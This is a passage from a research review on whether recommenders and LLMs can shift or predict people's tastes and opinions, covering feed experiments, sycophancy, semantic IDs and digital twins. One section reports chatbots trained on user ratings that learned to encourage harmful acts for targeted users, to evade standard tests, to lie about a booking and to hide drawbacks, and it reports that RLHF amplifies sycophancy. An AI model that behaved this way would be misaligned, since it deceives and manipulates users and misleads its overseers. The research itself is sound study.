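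One proposal is to consult meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish she liked them because she feels she is missing out. People also care how their tastes change, and generally prefer that it happen through learning rather than manipulation. A recommender that could predict its effect on a user could ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content before they watch.

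It would still need to make that forecast, which is the hard part of the approach that Ashton and Franklin criticise. They also concede that a recommender could first influence users' meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their apparent approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so this would probably be harder, but how much harder is unknown.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

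Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A chatbot in training usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answers, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. When the feedback comes from users, the chatbot can learn what pleases a particular kind of person.

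Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other LLMs. Some users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and rewarded answers that gave it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was giving them that encouragement, despite its earlier safety training.

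The chatbot went on doing so when only 2 per cent of users gave such ratings. It learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but not in others. With filtering, a chatbot whose booking tool was broken stopped lying that it had booked the trip, but began to talk users out of travelling.

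Most of this is pandering, because the chatbot gave users encouragement they already wanted and did not shift their preferences. One setting comes closer to the incentive argument. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers designed the setting so that those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. The conversations in these experiments also lasted only one or two exchanges, and when the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

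### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to affirm a user's view even when the facts or good judgement count against it. Like the encouragement in the therapy experiment, it starts from what the user already thinks, so it might harden a view but doesn't let the operator choose which one. But studying its origins is the best available test of whether training on approval changes a chatbot as the incentive argument predicts.

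Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. For mild training, the change in how often the chatbot agrees with a false claim is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $p$ is how often it agreed before, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and the bracket is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. Suppose the chatbot agreed 20 per cent of the time, the reward gap is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If it had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the rise would be a quarter of a point, so a model that is sure of its facts is hard to corrupt in this way. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were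 common.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement with the user in three sets of human ratings. In a set Anthropic collected from paid workers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from users of a public site and 1.5 points in a set designed to capture diverse values. In many cases the user was right, so the agreeable answer deserved to be preferred.

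Approval training may also come too late to be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on human or automated preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Much of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. SmolLM3, for instance, sided with the user's stated opinion 71.4 per cent of the time before this imitation stage, and 91.8 per cent of the time both after it and after preference training.

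However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 LLMs in which training on preferences did amplify sycophancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing LLMs around users' well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attribute such problems to giving too much weight to short-term approval. The findings are compatible if training on the usual sets of annotator ratings encourages agreement only weakly, while training on live user ratings encourages it more strongly. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed datasets, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when a company retrains its chatbot on users' recent ratings.

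Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models information about the user affected inappropriate agreement more than the training changes they tested. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Rewarding one small model for qualities like empathy and supportiveness, compared with playing those qualities down, changed it by 2.95 points, even though the researchers had picked the qualities most likely to cause trouble. So a chatbot that knows a person better may defer to her more, which is close to the opposite of steering her.

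### Do real systems look far enough ahead?

The main reply to the incentive argument is that deployed systems optimize over too short a period, and model long-term changes in taste too poorly, to act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally optimized for the short term, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also described a growing trend towards training for long-term engagement, including work by YouTube and Meta.

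A long horizon helps little without a good model of $f$. The system in the worked example knew in advance that each showing of B would add 0.02. A real system would have to learn this by showing B to people who prefer A, and if it stopped the trial after ten rounds, B would have done worse than A. It would have to repeat this for millions of items and for people whose tastes change at different speeds and are also influenced by friends, school and the news. If the system gets $f$ wrong, it gives up clicks now to build a taste that never develops.

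This is a good reason to doubt that today's feeds carry out elaborate plans to reshape people. It is a weaker reason to think they don't change tastes, since a short-sighted system can happen to recommend item B, and Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender did shift its simulated users' tastes. The argument could also weaken as AI improves. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training gets better. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past choices alone, and it predicted their simulated users' tastes almost as well as a model that knew the true rules. But those tastes varied along a single dimension, and the researchers expected that modeling real people would require far more data, and more varied data.

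## Have feeds been shown to change people's tastes or political attitudes?

Researchers have tested whether feeds change real people as well as simulated ones by altering what people see and then surveying them. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes. Some found that a feed can move opinion a little, but none tested whether a feed could bring it to a level chosen beforehand.

### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

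During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch a sample of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than users who kept the ranked feed. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends.

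None of this had a significant effect on their opinions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters. The study was unlikely to have missed a large effect on affective polarisation, because it was big enough to detect a change of about 0.03 SD, which would move someone in the middle of the group past about one more person in 100.

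However, the chronological feed changed several things at once, which may have had opposite effects. More untrustworthy content could have made people more hostile while fewer insults made them less so. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed only one thing, reducing how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and attitudes still didn't change. A third experiment reduced reshared posts, with the same result, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

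These experiments removed the ranked feed for people who were already using it. If the feed had already influenced them, removing it for three months might not undo that influence.

### Turning it on for users of X

In 2023, users of X could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so researchers could test the effect of switching in either direction. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. They surveyed the users in July, randomly assigned each person to a feed and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey, and 85 per cent of them said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

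About three-quarters of the participants had been on the ranked feed before the study and the rest on the chronological feed, so there were two experiments. The researchers switched some of the 1,206 chronological-feed users to the ranked feed and compared them with those who stayed. They also switched some of the 3,759 ranked-feed users to the chronological feed and compared them with those who stayed on the ranked one.

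Turning the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Users whose algorithm was turned on were more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

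Turning the algorithm off also moved the same index in a conservative direction, but by only 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. This half of the experiment was three times as large as the other, so it would very probably have detected a reversal close to 0.12 SD. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effect

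Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, while posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

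People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which show only accounts that a user follows. By the end of the study, those feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see many of these posts. This could also explain the Meta results, because people in those experiments kept the friends and pages they had already chosen.

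The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names with the researchers. Of those switched to the ranked feed, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who were not, a difference of roughly ten people in groups of about 280.

Another, simpler explanation is that people who have formed a view about the Trump investigations have no particular reason to drop it when their feed changes, whoever they follow.

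The people who began on the chronological feed were also unusual, because they had chosen to leave the default, ranked feed. They were slightly older and better educated than the others. The contrast between turning the algorithm on and turning it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Turning the algorithm on might therefore have a different effect on the majority who never left the default.

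### Did anyone choose the direction?

The X experiment shows that a feed shifted opinion, but not that anyone wanted it to. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, as one would expect from a system built to increase engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention, since the most engaging political posts were conservative.

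Outsiders can't check whether anyone adjusted the ranking for political reasons, and the timing of the experiment doesn't settle the question. Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment, but he publicly endorsed Trump about a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. They also note that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

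Even if somebody had intended the shift, it would not have been very accurate steering. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. An owner trying to move users to the right would have made conservatives somewhat more conservative on a few issues but failed to win over Democrats. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may change too, but only over a much longer period than a few weeks.

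### Moving hostile posts up or down

In another experiment on X, the researchers did choose the direction in which to change the feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered users' "For you" feeds before they saw them. An LLM scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

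The study took place in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days of normal feeds, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. They inserted extra hostile posts into another group's feeds, taking them from other participants' feeds and matching them to each user's politics. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

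Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan animosity in the United States. That number of years is large partly because feelings change slowly from one year to the next.

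This experiment comes closest to steering of all the feed experiments here, because the researchers predicted effects in both directions and found both. They could do this because an LLM let them sort posts by content, whereas the Meta experiments sorted them by date or source. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when they turned on X's whole algorithm, so what a feed selects for seems to matter more than whether an algorithm ranks it.

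But it is much easier to move attitudes in a chosen direction than by a chosen amount. Suppose an operator wanted to warm people's feelings by exactly 2 degrees. The average effect of 2.11 degrees is close to that, but the plausible range runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice what the operator wanted.

The results also don't give an operator a reliable way to calculate how large an intervention to make. One treatment cut hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other increased them by 23 per cent, yet the two shifted feelings by similar amounts. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the first shift should have been about four times as large as the second. The results are too imprecise to rule out that proportional relationship.

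Neither treatment produced a significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, so a platform tracking only those numbers might not have noticed that its users' feelings had changed. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment ended and did not test whether it lasted. The treatments also raised or lowered people's anger and sadness by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey.

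### Different videos, similar opinions

A more alarming claim is that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers by leading them towards ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, running four experiments with 8,883 participants on a copy of YouTube they had built.

In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but changed the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four agreed with the video the person had just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

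The slanted version changed what people watched. Liberals' share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points, and conservatives' share fell by 12. But opinions on the two issues barely moved. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues calculate that their experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a large immediate change.

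The treatment was weak, though. Each person made at most four choices, so the 12 per cent difference amounted to about half a video more on one side, in a session of about 23 minutes. Moderates' opinions did shift slightly in some cases depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, which suggests that a stronger treatment can have an effect.

The fourth experiment addressed the fear of growing extremism more directly. The researchers gave people no choice of videos and showed them a fixed sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on opinions than the others. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and that very extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones.

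Neither design based recommendations on a person's own viewing history, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a recommender could do with detailed knowledge of its user. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which Haroon and colleagues got people to watch more balanced news but again found no detectable effect on attitudes.

### Star ratings and film recommendations

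Political opinions may be unusually hard to change, since people defend them and tie them to a party. Tastes might be easier to change, because few people defend something like a three-star rating for a sitcom.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports laboratory experiments in which people saw a system's prediction of how much they would like a television show or a joke, then gave their own rating. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions. People's ratings moved towards the altered predictions, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The effect was weaker when people had reason to doubt the system's reliability.

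Accurate steering would need a proportional response, which would let somebody work out how far to shift a prediction to get a given rating. But a change in a rating isn't necessarily a change in taste. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four may take the predicted four stars on the screen as a hint. If many people do this, the system's predictions will also look more accurate than they are.

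In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues randomly varied which films the recommendation site MovieLens showed each user as recommendations. They also asked users how much they expected to like films they hadn't seen. A recommendation can make people aware of a film and also give them reason to think they would enjoy it, and this design let the researchers separate the two effects. Recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness alone could explain. They changed how much people expected to like films, particularly films they had been unsure about.

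These users learned about the films, which is different from coming to want another kind of film. The extra podcast plays in the Spotify experiment could also reflect new information rather than a change in taste. To show a lasting change in taste, a study would have to find people making different choices months later, and neither the rating experiments nor the MovieLens experiment tested for that.

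### Would years of exposure add up?

A common reply to these small effects is that people use feeds for years, while the experiments lasted between 23 minutes and three months. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out effects of long exposure. Suppose that a feed shifts opinion by 0.02 SD every three months, slightly less than the Meta experiment could detect, and that a fraction $k$ of the accumulated shift survives each quarter. After $n$ quarters the total is

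$$S_n = 0.02 \times (1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1})$$

If none of each quarter's 0.02 SD shift fades, the total after ten years is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 SD, an enormous change in public opinion. If 90 per cent survives each quarter, the total is about 0.2 SD. If half survives, the total never exceeds 0.04 SD, and most of that comes in the first year. The total therefore depends on how long the shifts last and whether people keep shifting at the same rate.

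The raw figures from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment allow a rough check of whether the effect of X's algorithm keeps growing for years. If it does, people who were already on the ranked feed before the study should be clearly more conservative than people who had used it for only seven weeks.

| View at the end of the study | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed for seven weeks | Already on ranked feed and stayed |
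|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| Considers Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

After seven weeks, the switched users were roughly level with people who had been on the ranked feed all along, as one would expect if the effect came quickly and then stopped growing. But this comparison isn't randomised, because people had picked their own feeds before the study, and those already on the ranked feed may have been less conservative to begin with. X also keeps changing its algorithm, so people who had used the ranked feed for years had not used the 2023 version the whole time.

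National trends are evidence against a very large accumulated effect of feeds on hostility between parties. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, found that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, while it rose in some other countries and fell in others. The American rise began long before social media, and people use much the same platforms in countries where polarisation fell. These trends are weak evidence about opinions on particular issues and no evidence about tastes.

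The experiments could also understate the effect because they changed each participant's feed but not her friends' feeds. They would therefore miss most of any influence that spreads through conversation.

If small shifts do add up over years, a platform that wanted to use them would have to measure them so it could adjust its recommendations. A simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could easily run an experiment that large, though Liu and colleagues had difficulty recruiting even their few thousand. The platform would still have to survey people's opinions repeatedly over several years, and rely on those who answered being typical of those who didn't.

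## Do more capable models predict people's preferences more accurately?

A platform could avoid many of those surveys if a model could predict its users' answers. An LLM seems well suited to this because it can use the reasons people give. When someone stops a war film after ten minutes, a recommender records only that she stopped. If she tells an assistant that her brother is serving abroad, an LLM can infer that she may avoid war documentaries for now but still enjoy a heist film. It can make similar guesses about a new film that has no viewing data yet.

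An LLM's training text also describes how tastes and beliefs go together in many places, so a few facts about a person may be enough for a sensible guess about their preferences. And assistants such as ChatGPT can store details from earlier conversations, in which people discuss things few people tell a streaming service, such as their health, marriages and money.

It's less clear how much models can learn about a person from conversation. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Peters and colleagues in which LLMs inferred people's personality traits from free-form chats better than earlier methods did. But in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models given a person's writing mostly predicted personality scores close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

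### Writing a film as a string of numbers

Some companies now build recommenders that work like LLMs. An LLM predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. These generative recommenders predict the next item from a user's history, so they need a way to write each item as tokens. They usually use semantic IDs, which *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) calls a core building block of these systems.

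To make an item's ID, a model first turns the item's description into a vector. The system finds the closest match in a fixed list of, say, 256 vectors, records the match's number and subtracts the match from the item's vector. It repeats this with the remainder and a second list, then with what is left and a third. Suppose a cooking video has the vector (0.74, 0.29). The closest entry in the first list is number 31, (0.70, 0.20), which leaves (0.04, 0.09). The closest entry to that in the second list is number 8, (0.05, 0.10), so the video's ID begins 31-8. Three lists of 256 hold 768 vectors in total but allow 16.8 million different IDs.

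Similar videos tend to have semantic IDs that start with the same numbers, so what the model learns about one carries over to others. A new video also gets an ID before anyone has watched it, which makes it easier to recommend. *IDs That Mean Something* reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have used semantic IDs in their ranking systems partly for this reason.

Larger recommenders often do better. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) says HSTU, a design from Meta, showed that quality can improve predictably with more computing power for training. But *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) found that a larger model or a longer item ID did not always improve results. *GEMs* (2026) notes that better scores on past data don't necessarily mean better results with real users.

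Companies check this with randomised experiments on live users, known as A/B tests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), which introduced HSTU, reported a gain of 12.4 per cent on its main engagement measure. In its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou reported that a generative recommender raised total time spent in its main app by 0.54 per cent and in a lighter version by 1.24 per cent. Likes or comments can rise by a tenth while people spend almost the same time on their phones. These gains are valuable to a large company, but like Netflix's gain from a decade of better algorithms, they are small compared with what older recommenders had already achieved.

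None of this needs an LLM that understands what people say, but *S-GRec* (2026) describes a system that uses one to help choose adverts in WeChat Channels, a Chinese video service. Running an LLM for every request would cost too much, so the system uses it only during training, to judge how well an advert suits a particular user. A smaller recommender learns from those judgements. In a test on 5 per cent of the advertising traffic, both revenue and user satisfaction rose, which suggests that the LLM supplied information that the clicks did not.

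### How closely can a model match people who contradict themselves?

A better test of whether an LLM can use what people say about themselves is to give it a long conversation with one person and see whether it can answer new questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, work and family life. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

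When people retook the General Social Survey, they repeated their earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often calculate normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats their earlier answers 80 per cent of the time and a model matches those answers 68 per cent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The first version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported a normalised accuracy of about 0.85 for simulations based on the interviews.

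Most of a 0.85 score is easy to achieve. Predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3 per cent of answers, a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The table therefore also shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and the table shows its results.

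| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Progress towards people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The data made more difference than the model. Opus 5.5 was on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, while replacing demographic facts with the interview and survey answers added 12.4 points. Opus 5.5's lead was about as large with the demographic facts as with the richer data, so it doesn't seem to have been much better at using what people had revealed about themselves. Some of its lead came from consistency, because GPT-4o's answers varied more when the researchers ran it twice. Once they corrected for that, the two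 models were indistinguishable on this survey. The researchers also prompted the models differently, so the comparison isn't perfect.

The task did not require an LLM either. Decision trees, a standard statistical method, matched 72.6 per cent of answers after learning from about 840 other participants' answers to each question. With only 200 participants' answers, they reached 69.8 per cent, about the same as Opus 5.5 with the interviews. Recommenders on platforms with millions of users already have other people's responses to most of the catalogue. An LLM should therefore help most with a new film or political issue that people have not yet responded to.

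Some of the accuracy also comes from facts rather than preferences. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model that knows someone is a full-time student can guess that she has no supervisor at work. When the participants played for real money, the model predicted their choices no better with their interview and survey answers than with demographic facts. Its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic facts, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they had no obvious reason to understate the method's accuracy.

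Of the data discussed here, the interviews are the most similar to an assistant's memory of its user. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of each interview, leaving 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Someone who talks to an assistant every day could soon reveal more than that, but she may talk mostly about recipes and spreadsheets. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion would do little to help predict how someone exercises.

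### Twins that answer unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is an LLM that imitates one real person, using data about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

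They measured a twin's accuracy as 1 minus the gap between its answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the gap is one step out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629, the LLM with no information about the person 0.734, a version with only demographic facts 0.746, and the full twins 0.748. The twins' other information, including the results of 19 personality tests, added 0.002, which could easily be chance.

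The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and people's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Suppose two people of the same age and background would rate a sitcom 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 would each be one point off, and so would predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person likes the sitcom more. A recommender needs only that ranking to choose whom to show the sitcom to. Someone who wants to raise a person's opinion from 4 to 5 also needs to know that it is 4. Even the twins' ranking was weak, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people's answers.

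Peng and colleagues also tried two more capable models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but still got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1.

The two studies can look contradictory. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were closer to the LLM's generic answers than to the real people. In a similar check by Park and colleagues, the best simulations agreed with the person on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' questions were more similar to the data they had about each person. They mostly predicted survey answers about work, family and society from an interview and a survey on much the same topics, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests to predict luxury shopping. Opus 5.5 may also be better at this than the models available to Peng and colleagues.

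### Accuracy about a group and accuracy about one person

A model can be right about a group and wrong about many of the people in it. Suppose that 70 per cent of a town's residents like jazz and the model knows nothing else about them. If it predicts that everyone likes jazz, it is right about 70 per cent of individuals but describes a town in which nobody dislikes it. If it instead assigns 70 per cent of residents at random to liking jazz, its picture of the town is perfect, but it is right about only

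$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

or 58 per cent of individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same tension in models that researchers train on large collections of human answers, where a better match to the group can reduce accuracy about single answers.

Errors about individuals don't necessarily cancel out in the average either. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of thousands of members of Pew's survey panel and compared the twins' answers with the members' own. Across nearly 300 questions, estimates based on the twins were off by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was larger for some groups, at 15.1 points for black Americans and 16.1 for Republicans and those who lean Republican.

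The twins also failed to track changes in opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Donald Trump's approval among real people fell from 37 per cent in January 2026 to 34 per cent in April, but his approval among the twins stayed at 46 per cent. The twins of Democrats were about right, but the twins of Republicans stayed at 88 per cent approval while real approval among Republicans fell from 72 to 69 per cent. A platform that used these twins to check whether its feed was changing opinion would have seen no change, so it would still need to survey real people.

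The researchers used the model's low reasoning setting, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But switching models can change the error without removing it. In a smaller test, Pew found that GPT-5.1 made the public look too extreme, while Opus 4.6 made it look too moderate.

### A simulated public with too little variety

A model of a culture has to get the variety of people's views right as well as the average. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that its simulated public was far too uniform. For example, 98 per cent of simulated people thought China gained more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42 per cent of real Americans. On nearly half of the questions, there was at least one answer that no simulated person chose. The simulation also stereotyped groups, with 97 per cent of simulated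 Hispanic adults likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43 per cent of real Hispanic adults.

Richer data helps a model match how much people's answers vary. Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's answers varied 70 per cent as much as people's when it had only demographic facts, and 87 per cent as much when it had interviews and survey answers. GPT-4o, a less capable model, did better with demographic facts alone, at 94 per cent.

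Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 even in the simulations with the richest data. Someone who used such a simulated population to plan a campaign would overestimate how often changing one opinion also changes others.

The errors tend to be worse for people who appear less in the training text. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that simulated answers lean towards those of rich Western democracies. Telling the model which country to imitate moves its answers in the right direction, but not far enough. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs flatten the views of smaller countries, and that which groups they favour varies arbitrarily by model and topic,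 which makes the bias harder to correct. In the United States, Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups answered the same questions twice.

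The best evidence that more capable models predict people's opinions more accurately comes from questions nobody has asked before. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 with a small model that runs on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion surveys the small model had learned from, about 6 per cent of each model's simulated answers would have to change to match the real results. On new questions, the figure was 4.7 per cent for the small model, 3.7 for Opus 5 and 3.3 for Opus 5.5. An LLM may not be necessary for familiar kinds of questions, though. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a purely statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

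### Outcomes that resist prediction

Some outcomes have been hard to predict with any model. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades and eviction. They had thousands of facts about each family, collected since the child's birth. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

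Popularity is also hard to predict. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, even with data on how far the same person's earlier posts had spread. Whether a post spreads depends partly on factors outside the post, such as who happens to see it first and whether they pass it on.

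Richer data might raise these limits. The Fragile Families teams had data on only about 4,000 families and no record of the children's daily lives. Park and colleagues cite work in which a model could accurately predict someone's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use. In their own study, each extra kind of data improved predictions of survey answers, but not of behaviour in the economic games.

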